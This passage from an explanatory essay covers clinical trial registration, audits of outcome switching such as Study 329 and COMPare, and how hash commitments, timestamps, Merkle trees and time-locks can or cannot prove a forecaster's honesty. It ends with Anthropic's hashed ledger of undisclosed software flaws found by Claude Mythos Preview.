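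Evidence from medicine on whether registration changes results is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in the pattern of results near the significance threshold after medical journals began requiring registration. They also cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors.

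### Late entries and missing results

Many researchers register late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that only 64% of 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017 had been registered prospectively. A late entry may not be a prior claim, because the researchers could already have seen some of the data. Researchers who wait for the results can also register a success and leave out a failure, which makes the registry less complete. The journal editors' policy should prevent this, but the 2022 antidepressant update notes that many journals that officially support the policy still publish unregistered or late-registered trials.

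Missing results are easier to count, because the registry lists the trials to check. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of these trials within the one-year deadline, and for 64% by the time of the study. The rate had not improved since July 2018, probably because of a lack of enforcement, according to DeVito and colleagues.

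Industry-sponsored trials had the highest reporting rate, at 50%, compared with 34% for trials with other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government's own trials, according to Fierce Biotech's coverage of the same study.

In the newest official count, which the FDA (2026) announced in April, 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The comparable figure from DeVito and colleagues was 36%, but the two counts used different methods, so the apparent improvement may not be real. On 30 March, the FDA had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

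Results may be missing from a registry for innocent reasons. Two lawyers told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that sponsors often don't know about the requirement or forget the deadline while they concentrate on a journal article. In the California study, only 46% of trials had results in the registry, but 81% had reported them somewhere within five years. These innocent lapses make sponsors with something to hide harder to spot than they would be if nearly everyone reported on time.

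The FDA can send a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and then fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day if the problem remains after 30 days. According to Al-Faruque, its website showed no fines in the previous five years. By mid-2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices, the oldest from April 2021. For each of the six dated notices sent before 2026, the page also listed a response letter within about ten months, so notices seem to get sponsors' attention.

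Outsiders have done much of the monitoring instead. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website that names sponsors with overdue trials, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The FDA still sends occasional noncompliance letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more, sent to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

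## Audits of switched outcomes in published trials

Outcome switching means reporting measures other than the planned ones without declaring the change. Most readers see only the published article, so they won't notice unless somebody compares it with the registry entry or the protocol (the trial's full written plan).

### Study 329

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), funded a trial comparing its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. The psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published the results of the trial, Study 329, in 2001. They described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" for this age group.

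The 1993 protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) compares these with the eight outcomes in the article. The last column below gives the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference from the placebo at least this large. Values of 0.05 or less count as significant.

| Outcome | In the protocol? | In the article? | p-value |
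|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total score on the Hamilton depression scale | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (Hamilton score of 8 or less, or at least halved) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression scale from a psychiatric interview | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Checklist of independent functioning | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception profile | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
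| Sickness impact scale | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse during later treatment | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
| Remission (Hamilton score of 8 or less) | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| Hamilton scale's single question on depressed mood | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| Interview's single question on depressed mood | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Share of patients with one of the top two improvement ratings | No | Yes | 0.02 |

Paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any outcome in the protocol. The article left out four of those outcomes and included four new ones, all significant. Jureidini and colleagues found that at least 19 outcomes had been added to the original eight, so paroxetine succeeded on four of at least 27. If the drug did nothing, one or two of 27 outcomes would be significant by chance on average. Four is more than that, but the four overlap. Two came from the Hamilton scale and two measured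 depressed mood, so a single chance pattern in the data could have made several of them significant.

Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared their depression measures in advance. Some of the new measures appear in documents from before October 1997, when the researchers learned which patients had taken which drug. But the interview question on depressed mood does not appear in any document until at least eight months after that date.

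Keller and colleagues also confused two similar outcomes. They wrote that paroxetine had beaten the placebo on response, a primary outcome, but the figures they gave were for remission, which was not in the protocol. A patient whose Hamilton score fell from 30 to 14 would have responded but would not be in remission. The article's defenders have pointed out that its main table gave all eight results accurately. But the table did not identify the two primary outcomes, and in 2007 other researchers were still reporting that the trial had succeeded on one of them.

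The article also played down harms. The company's own report listed serious adverse events in 11 of 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of 87 on placebo. At least eight patients on paroxetine harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts, compared with one on placebo. According to the article, the treating doctors attributed only one serious event, a headache, to paroxetine.

In 2003 Keller and colleagues explained that they believed paroxetine worked and that the Hamilton scale had been the wrong measure. They may have been sincere, but they could have made that argument in the original article by reporting that the planned measures had shown no significant benefit and that they had then looked at others.

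Jureidini could make the comparison only because a lawsuit had forced GSK to hand over about 10,000 pages of documents. The law firm suing GSK had hired him to review them. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial's full data and again found no significant benefit on any prespecified outcome. Hamilton depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. Jureidini was also on this team, and another member had testified for people suing GSK over the drug. However, the team published its detailed data tables and code, so sceptics can check the result.

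### COMPare's check of 67 trials

By 2015 registries had made this kind of comparison possible without a lawsuit. A team at the University of Oxford set up the COMPare project to check every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November that year. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, researchers should report every prespecified outcome, and declare and explain any changes made after the trial began.

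For each trial in *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a team member looked for a protocol that listed the prespecified outcomes. If there was none, they used the last version of the registry entry from before the trial started. They then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome. A second person checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. If the article declared a change, COMPare counted the outcome as correctly reported.

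| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters needed | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
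| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

Some of the 58 trials (87%) that needed a correction letter had no fault except a missing or added secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome. The journals differed widely, but the *BMJ* and *Annals* figures come from only eight trials combined.

COMPare sent each letter within the journal's deadline and kept it to the facts, without speculating about motives. *Annals* and the *BMJ* posted the letters online immediately, while *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print those it accepted. The median delay across all 23 published letters was 99 days. The *BMJ* issued the only formal correction to a trial's outcome reporting.

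### The journals' objections

Editors at *Annals* argued that registry entries were often "outdated, vague or erroneous", and said they relied mainly on protocols. Goldacre and colleagues replied that COMPare also preferred protocols and used registry entries only as a last resort. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One trial's article said the protocol was available on request, but when COMPare requested it, the drug company Gilead said it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring researchers to submit protocols for publication with their trials, a change it said it had already planned.

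An entry from before the trial is useful because it predates the results, so the complaint that entries are outdated misses the point of prespecification. Vagueness is a better objection, since an auditor can't tell whether researchers changed an outcome they never clearly defined. But a vague outcome is a fault in the trial's plan, and readers need to know about it too. In one *Annals* trial, COMPare found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

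*Annals* editors also objected that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their plans, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". COMPare agreed that plans can change. Under its *Methods*, a change did not count as switching if the trial's article disclosed it. At the end of the project, the COMPare team itself added two measures that were not in its protocol, including the share of trials with a public protocol, and identified both as additions in its article.

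A researcher who had worked on trials for 20 years commented on *Top journals give mixed response*, Retraction Watch's interview with Goldacre, arguing that scientists should publish unexpected findings, as Alexander Fleming did with penicillin. COMPare replied that researchers could publish as many as they liked if they labelled them as new. Readers who know that an outcome was added later can treat it as an idea for another trial to test. Otherwise they will give it the same weight as a prediction that came true.

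Declaring a switched outcome doesn't remove the bias. COMPare did not judge researchers' reasons for a change, so a trial that switched to a more flattering outcome and declared the switch would have passed. To make a declaration more useful, researchers should also disclose whether they had seen any results when they made the change.

*NEJM* and *JAMA* editors cited lack of space for omitting prespecified outcomes. COMPare replied that journals had found room for an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. This reply is weaker for *NEJM*, because its 22 trials added 63 such outcomes but omitted 214 prespecified secondary ones, so dropping the additions would not have freed enough space. But researchers can report the rest in an online appendix, and COMPare counted outcomes reported there as correct. Researchers also have reasons other than space. *Identifying outcome reporting bias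 in randomised trials on PubMed* surveyed trial authors, whose most common reasons for omitting measures of benefit included lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance.

An NEJM editor who rejected one letter wrote that "any interested reader" could compare the article with the protocol and the registry. Readers could do this for most NEJM trials, since 19 of the 22 had a public protocol from before the trial, but only ten of the 45 trials in other journals had one. Checking a single trial took COMPare between one and seven hours. Few doctors will do that for an article they have no reason to doubt, and Goldacre and colleagues argued that readers expect peer reviewers to have done it already.

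NEJM editors also said they had found no clinically meaningful discrepancies. Goldacre's team disagreed, and gave Retraction Watch the example of a kidney cancer trial that had reported only four of its ten prespecified outcomes. The missing outcomes included patients' anxiety and depression at six months. Still, COMPare counted discrepancies without measuring whether they made treatments look better, so its results cannot show how far the discrepancies misled doctors.

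NEJM gave journalists a list of nine alleged errors in COMPare's assessments of two trials, and COMPare rejected all nine. In one case, the trial's researchers had planned to test for the hepatitis C virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors had pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment. COMPare was judging its own work, but it had published its assessment of every outcome, and trial authors had strong reasons to look for mistakes. Their feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

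### How common switching is

COMPare covered six weeks at five prestigious journals, but other studies have found switching across much of medicine. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan, Hròbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) examined trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. The committees had copies of the protocols, so Chan's team could check trials that had never been in a public registry. According to the summary by Jureidini and colleagues, the primary outcomes in the article differed from those in the protocol in 62% of the trials studied. The articles were also more likely to report significant results than non-significant ones.

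*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled research up to the end of 2019. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, based on 70 articles that checked 6,314 studies. For secondary outcomes, the range is 50% to 75%. Only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. Many of the articles did not record whether studies disclosed their discrepancies, so the estimates for primary and secondary outcomes include some declared changes.

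These ranges are for the average across all the articles, and the results of individual audits vary far more. According to the review, another audit of the same kind could find primary outcome discrepancies in anywhere from 10% to 68% of its studies.

*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a recent paper in the *BMJ*, examined 124 studies that compared treated and untreated patients without assigning treatments at random. Researchers had registered each study within a month of starting it. Primary outcomes had changed in 60 of the studies (48%), and researchers explained the change in only two of those 60.

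Part of the variation comes from what auditors count as a discrepancy. The same 67 COMPare trials give a rate of 87% if any undeclared change to any outcome counts, and 19% if only unreported primary outcomes count. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switched primary outcomes in 104 of 212 trials (49%), but 21 of these had changed only the date or unit of measurement, and excluding them lowers the rate to 39%. A change of date can still matter, because a drug that helps at week four may have stopped helping by week twelve.

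Auditors must also choose which version of a registry entry to use. If researchers edit the entry during the trial and then report the edited outcome, the article will match the latest version but not the original. The 2023 review found weak evidence that audits using the latest version reported fewer discrepancies.

Differences in definitions probably don't explain most of the variation, though. The review also pooled narrower categories, such as the complete omission of a primary outcome, and the rates still differed widely between audits. The medical fields and journals that auditors chose probably matter too.

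Audits agree less on whether switching usually favours significant results. In the *BMJ* study, it did in 44 of the 57 cases that could be assessed (77%). The 2023 review puts the share at 49% to 66%, and *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found it in only six of 16 trials. None of these figures is conclusive, because auditors often can't see the result of an outcome that researchers left out.

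### What an audit needs

An audit can miss switched outcomes if the original plan was vague. The *BMJ* study counted a primary outcome as completely prespecified if the researchers had registered what they would measure, when, in what form (such as the change from the start of the study) and how they would summarise it for each group. Only 24% of the studies met this standard. Suppose researchers register only "depression", then use two depression scales at three dates, and can report either the average score or the share of patients below a threshold. They have 12 outcomes to choose from, and an auditor would find no discrepancy whichever one they chose. If the outcomes were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12).

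Somebody also has to be responsible for checking. In COMPare's correspondence, *NEJM* left the task to readers, *JAMA* blamed inaccurate entries on the people who oversee registries, and *The Lancet* left the trials' authors to answer the letters. Giving peer reviewers more information may not be enough. In an experiment mentioned in the 2023 review, sending them details of a study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study, tested whether journals could instead assign one reviewer specifically to compare the manuscript with the registration, but it does not establish whether this would reduce switching.

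Journals are better placed than outsiders to check trials for switched outcomes. COMPare had to be almost certain of each discrepancy before writing to a journal, whereas an editor who notices a possible one can ask the authors to explain it. The editor can also refuse to publish the article until they do. Journals used this power in 2005 to make researchers register their trials. COMPare could only send letters, and it dropped its plans to continue monitoring because the workload was heavy and journals rejected most of its letters.

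Consequences can come decades after publication. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, as well as allegations that it had helped to prepare a misleading article on Study 329. The journal did not add a warning notice to the article until 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice did not specify the concerns. A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

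## Sealed predictions and what a published hash proves

A trial registry makes a plan public from the start, but some predictions have to stay secret for a while because publishing them might change the outcome or help someone do harm. Anthropic has published hashes of reports on software flaws it can't yet describe publicly, and mathematicians have posted encrypted answers to test questions. To prove when they had written something, people used to mail themselves a sealed letter and rely on the postmark. A hash commitment serves the same purpose with a short code that anyone can check once the document is released.

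### Making and opening a commitment

A cryptographic hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. To seal a prediction, a forecaster

1. writes out the prediction, *m*;
2. generates a long random value, *r*;
3. computes the hash H(*r*, *m*) and publishes it, keeping *r* and *m* secret;
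4. publishes *r* and *m* after the event.

Anyone can then compute H(*r*, *m*) and compare it with the published hash. If the two match, the forecaster must have had the prediction when the hash was published.

In *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, Rotem (2023) compares a commitment to a locked, opaque box. A commitment is hiding if other people can't learn anything about the prediction from the hash, and binding if the forecaster can't later reveal a different prediction that matches the same hash.

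Hiding depends on *r*. Everts's *Commitments* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors played over the phone. If Alice sends only the hash of "rock", Bob can hash all three words, find the match, and answer "paper". A sealed "yes" is just as easy to guess, and a computer could try even a million likely sentences in seconds. If Alice adds 128 random bits as *r*, Bob also has to guess which of the 2^128 possible values she used, and a machine trying a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

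The random value *r* needs a fixed length or a marker showing where it ends. Otherwise, a forecaster who joins *r* to the prediction and hashes "k7vunlikely" could later claim either that *r* was "k7v" and the prediction "unlikely", or that *r* was "k7vun" and the prediction "likely".

Binding depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody can in practice find two documents with the same hash. This is a demanding requirement because a dishonest forecaster can choose both documents, preparing a huge number and looking for any two that match. Among *q* documents there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and if the hash is *n* bits long, each pair matches with probability 1/2^*n*. A match therefore becomes likely once *q* reaches about 2^(*n*/2), which is 2^64 documents for a 128-bit hash and 2^128 for a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, provided the function has no weakness that allows a shortcut.

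### Twelve predictions with one hash

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced on 30 November 2007 that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the result. They published a hash and promised to release the matching document after the vote.

Further down the same page, they explained how they had cheated. They had made twelve PDF files with the same hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012) reports that their prediction was correct, but after the election they could have published whichever file named the winner and discarded the rest.

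The trick relied on a weak hash function, MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had found MD5 collisions in 2004, but their method required the two documents to be identical apart from a few random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues could start from two documents with different contents. MD5 processes a document in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. Stevens and colleagues calculated meaningless data for each file that brought both to the same internal state, and hid it in an invisible image. The rest of both files was identical, so the hashes matched.

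Giving twelve files the same hash required eleven such collisions. Each took less than two days on one PlayStation and a PC, so all eleven would take about three weeks at most. The group started with eight candidates and added four more, including Al Gore, after he won the Nobel Peace Prize.

A reader who received only one of the files could not have detected the fraud, because each contained a single candidate's name, even in its hidden data. An honest forecaster who used MD5 therefore could not have proved their honesty. By 2009 Stevens and colleagues had reduced the number of steps needed for this kind of collision to about 2^39, roughly 33 million times fewer than the 2^64 needed without a shortcut. Using a stronger hash function is an effective remedy.

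### The World Cup tweets

Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the July 2014 World Cup final with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. The Twitter account @FifNdhs seemed to have predicted all of this the day before, and presented its predictions as proof that FIFA, football's governing body, was corrupt.

Maloy, in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, describes how to fake a successful prediction. An account's owner posts a prediction for every possible outcome while the account is locked, so the public can't read it, then deletes the wrong guesses and unlocks it. Someone took a screenshot of the FIFA account before its owner deleted the wrong guesses.

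The trick needed few tweets because each one dealt with only one aspect of the match. Suppose the owner wanted to cover 20 scorelines, six ways of winning (either team, in normal time, extra time or on penalties), 40 possible scorers and the four periods in which a goal might come. These could combine in up to 19,200 ways, but 20 + 6 + 40 + 4 = 70 tweets would be enough.

Each surviving tweet was a real claim made in advance, and its owner couldn't change the date. Stevens and colleagues had one commitment that they could open in twelve ways, whereas the owner of @FifNdhs made many commitments and showed only a few. A stronger hash function would not prevent this selective disclosure. Lumley (2014) pointed out in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* that a tweet proves its author made that forecast, but doesn't prove that the same person posted no others.

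Lumley allowed two exceptions. A tweet is good evidence if many people shared it before the match, or if it describes something extremely unlikely, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final. The first exception also applies to sealed predictions, because people who noted a hash in advance did not know whether the prediction would come true.

The exception for improbable events does not apply as easily to sealed predictions. It depends on the assumption that nobody would post enough tweets to cover all the unlikely outcomes, but a program can seal a million predictions in seconds. Wrong sealed predictions are also less embarrassing than wrong tweets. A screenshot would show only random-looking characters, so the forecaster wouldn't need to delete them.

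### Dates that the forecaster can't change

A hash on the forecaster's own website proves little about timing, since the forecaster could have added it after the event and backdated it. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta state that to show a document existed before a certain moment, you have to use it to cause an event other people can observe. They suggest printing a hash in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies.

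The company Surety has used this approach since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). At regular intervals, Surety combines its customers' hashes with the previous interval's code to make a new code, which it publishes in the *New York Times*. Surety can't add a document to an earlier interval, because that would change a code already in print. Customers still have to trust Surety not to turn them away, and the newspaper to print the same code in every copy.

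If a forecast is about the distant future, the hash function may become insecure before the date arrives. Bayer and colleagues showed that a document's owner can renew its timestamp by using a newer method to stamp the document together with its old certificate, as long as this happens before anyone breaks the old method. Renewing the certificate alone, as Haber and Stornetta had earlier proposed, fails if someone later learns to find collisions, because the old certificate could then fit a different document.

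None of this limits how many predictions a forecaster can make. Getting 32 timestamps is as easy as getting one, and the letters sent to victims of the stock-tip scam had reliable postmarks too.

### Logs that only grow

A forecaster can make deletions visible by keeping a numbered log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 7, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. But a forecaster who controls the whole log can also rewrite every later entry, and readers who never saw the old version won't notice.

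*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard (Mih, 2026), proposes that a log's owner regularly send a signed "checkpoint" to independent witnesses. Each checkpoint contains the number of entries and a code that depends on all of them, but the entries stay private. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it accepted and confirms a new one only if the new log extends the old. The owner must also declare the longest allowed gap between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable.

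For a track record, the most useful part of a checkpoint is the number of entries, which gives readers the denominator while the predictions are still sealed. Mih lets owners add dummy entries to hide this number. A forecaster who wants credit for a complete record should not add them, because readers couldn't distinguish a dummy from a failed prediction.

A witnessed checkpoint also proves only that the entries it covers existed by the time the witness confirmed it. If a forecaster sends checkpoints every Sunday and a match takes place on Wednesday, readers can't tell whether an entry was made on Tuesday or Thursday. A prediction should therefore count only if, before the outcome, a witness confirmed a checkpoint that covers it.

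Witnesses also help protect readers of public logs from dishonest operators. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It warns that a log operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to trust the operator. If all readers rely on the same witnesses, the operator has to deceive the witnesses too. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* argues that several witnesses working together can protect against these split views.

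A simpler option is to let someone else run the log. A user of the forum LessWrong called George, who works in AI, built a web app that seals predictions and publishes them automatically on a chosen date. Users cannot delete a prediction, because George wanted to stop people from making many similar claims and removing the ones that failed. But users have to trust George, because the app's server receives each prediction before encrypting it and George could decrypt the stored ones early.

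### One root for 32 forecasts

A forecaster who knows in advance how many predictions they will make can commit to all of them at once with a Merkle tree. To build one for 32 forecasts, they hash each forecast, then pair up the hashes and hash each pair, which leaves 16. Repeating this leaves 8, 4, 2 and finally one hash, called the root, which changes if any forecast is changed.

To reveal a single forecast, the forecaster publishes it along with five other hashes, one from each level of the tree. With these, a reader can recompute the root and confirm that the forecast was in the tree. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the number of forecasts, so a tree of a million forecasts needs only 20.

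A Merkle root can be misleading evidence because a single hash can cover any number of forecasts. A forecaster could put a million incompatible forecasts into one tree, publish the root, and later reveal only the one that came true. The 20 extra hashes needed to link that forecast to the root would not look suspicious, because timestamping services merge documents from many customers in the same way. A root therefore guards against selective disclosure only if the forecaster declares the number of forecasts beforehand and eventually reveals all of them.

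If a forecaster opens every forecast, readers can recompute the root from the full list, using a procedure Laurie and colleagues set out. Readers would catch a forecaster who declared 32 forecasts but put 33 in the tree, because the 32 opened forecasts would not produce the published root. Laurie and colleagues also hash single entries differently from pairs, which prevents anyone from passing off two hidden entries as one.

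The table uses the earlier example of a forecaster who answers five yes-or-no questions in all 32 possible ways. It compares sealing each sequence of answers separately with putting all 32 under one root.

| | 32 separate hashes, one opened | One root over 32 numbered forecasts, all opened |
|---|---|---|
| Published beforehand | 32 codes, perhaps under different names | One code and the number 32 |
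| Published afterwards | One forecast and its random value | All 32 forecasts and their random values |
| What readers can confirm | The forecast existed before the outcome | All 32 existed before the outcome, and the tree held no others |
| If the forecaster withholds a failure | Readers may never know it existed | Readers see a missing number and can't recompute the root from the full list |
| What the record looks like | Five correct answers out of five | One perfect sequence and 31 that contradict it |

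The root exposes the trick. It also helps an honest forecaster, since readers can calculate a success rate from the full list.

If all the outcomes arrive on the same day, a single document listing every forecast, with one hash, works as well as a tree. A tree is useful when outcomes arrive at different times, because the forecaster can open each forecast as it falls due. Each forecast then needs its own random value, because opening one reveals the hash of its neighbour in the tree, and anyone could guess a neighbour that contained only the word "no".

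### Making the forecaster open it

A forecaster who did badly might never open any of their sealed predictions. Rotem describes a coin-tossing procedure with the same weakness. Alice seals her coin toss, Bob announces his, and the two results together decide who wins. Alice learns the outcome before she has to open her commitment, so she can refuse to open it if she loses, though Bob at least knows that she refused.

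Readers of a sealed forecast are in Bob's position only if they know when to expect an answer. A forecaster can promise to open all 32 forecasts by a certain date and accept that any still sealed after that will count as wrong. Grossman's argument then applies, and readers can treat silence as bad news because everyone knows there is something to disclose. But readers can't force the forecaster to keep the promise. The forecaster might claim to have lost the random values, or say that the information is still dangerous, and the hash won't help anyone judge whether that is true.

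With time-lock encryption, the forecaster publishes an encrypted file that becomes readable after a set time, and the forecaster cannot prevent this. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, distinguishes between designs that rely on a slow puzzle and designs that rely on somebody releasing a key.

A puzzle has to be slow to solve even for someone with thousands of computers. A short key that takes about a year to guess doesn't meet this requirement, because thousands of computers can share the guessing, and one of them might get lucky on the first day. Gwern's *Time-lock encryption* explains a better method, which is to square a number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help much, but the puzzle's creator can use a mathematical shortcut to prepare it quickly.

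It is still hard to predict how long such a puzzle will last. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published one that required about 80 trillion squarings and that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary PC chip, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Another team, using specialised hardware, was about to finish after only two months. The delay also starts only when someone begins working on the puzzle, and readers may not bother to run a computer for months to open a stranger's forecast.

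Gailly and colleagues instead use the League of Entropy, a network that had 23 computers when they wrote, run by companies, universities and foundations. Every 30 seconds the network publishes a signature on the next number in a sequence. A forecaster can encrypt a file so that anyone can read it once the network publishes the signature on a particular future number. This sets a precise release date and takes hardly any computing. But enough members of the network could conspire to open the file early, and if the network shut down before the release date, nobody would get the key.

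Time-locks make it harder to hide a failed forecast if readers have the file and know whose it is. The forecaster could encrypt nonsense instead of a forecast, but readers would find this out on the opening date and could count it as a failure.

### Second identities and vague wording

All these methods can show that a particular set of forecasts is complete, but not that the forecaster had no other set, and Mih acknowledges that a log does not prove that it is its owner's only one. As in the stock-tip scam, our forecaster with 32 sequences of answers could start 32 logs under different names and put one sequence in each. Every log would be complete, witnessed and opened on time, and one would have a perfect score.

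The best defence is probably to tie each log to a person or organisation that readers can identify. Keeping a second log would be riskier for a company than for an anonymous forecaster, because a company has a registered name and employees who might reveal the log. A company could also promise to put all its forecasts on a subject in one log. Keeping a second one would then clearly break that promise, though the promise wouldn't help readers discover it.

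Readers can also protect themselves by choosing whom to follow before the outcomes are known. Someone who picks one of the 32 logs at random has only a 1-in-32 chance of picking the perfect one, so if that log turns out to be perfect, the result is as surprising as it looks. This doesn't hold for a reader who first hears about the log afterwards.

Sealing a forecast does not make vague wording clearer either. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for recording the histories of AI agents, notes that a seal shows only that content has not changed, not that it was true. If a forecaster publishes the hash of a prediction that AI will "disrupt medicine", they cannot change the wording undetected, but they can still decide later what "disrupt" means.

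Secrecy can even make this worse. Critics of a public forecast can ask what "disrupt" means before anyone knows the outcome, but if the forecast is sealed, they can't ask until the forecaster has seen the outcome and knows which answer would be most convenient.

Forecasters can avoid much of this by publishing the question and the grading rule and sealing only the answer. George's app has a public "premise" for each sealed claim, which could serve this purpose, although George describes it only as a teaser. If a forecaster publishes 32 numbered questions and seals one answer to each, readers know in advance what would count as a mistake. The forecaster also can't answer both "yes" and "no" to the same question without using a second log.

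## Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no released fix and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of a few of its reports and promised to release the reports later. In May it extended the idea to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November.

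### The fifteen hashes from April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), lists 15 hashes of flaw reports and working attacks. The targets include web browsers, operating systems and a phone's lock screen. Six of the hashes seem to be for three reports and their matching attacks, so the 15 probably represent about 12 flaws. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

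A footnote includes the caveat that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file "could be empty". Readers therefore had to trust Anthropic until it released the documents. Even then, they could confirm that it had found about a dozen flaws, but not that it had found thousands.

The post does give the total number of attempts behind some of its examples. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that they could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The full thousand runs cost almost $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings. They also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an attack succeeded. The post describes two of the successful attacks.

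On 17 July all 15 hashes were still unopened. Each deadline falls 135 days after Anthropic reports the flaw, but Anthropic did not publish the dates of its reports. For flaws it had reported by the day of the post, the last possible deadline was 20 August, and it is unclear whether Anthropic met it. Readers can't work out the deadlines for any flaws reported later.

Anthropic could probably have released at least one document sooner. It concerned a flaw in cryptography software that became public on the day of the post. Anthropic usually waited about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which would have meant publishing around 22 May. Readers can't use the ledger to open this document's hash or the other 14, because the ledger uses a different version of the hash function. Anthropic can open them only by releasing the original files.

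In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was refusing to release details and just saying "trust us". But security researchers normally keep a flaw secret while the software's maintainers work on a fix, usually for up to 90 days. Anthropic therefore had good reason to withhold the details at first, provided it later revealed the contents behind the hashes on time.

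### How the ledger works

Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May as part of a dashboard of statistics. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. He also warned that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to the maintainers, not made public.

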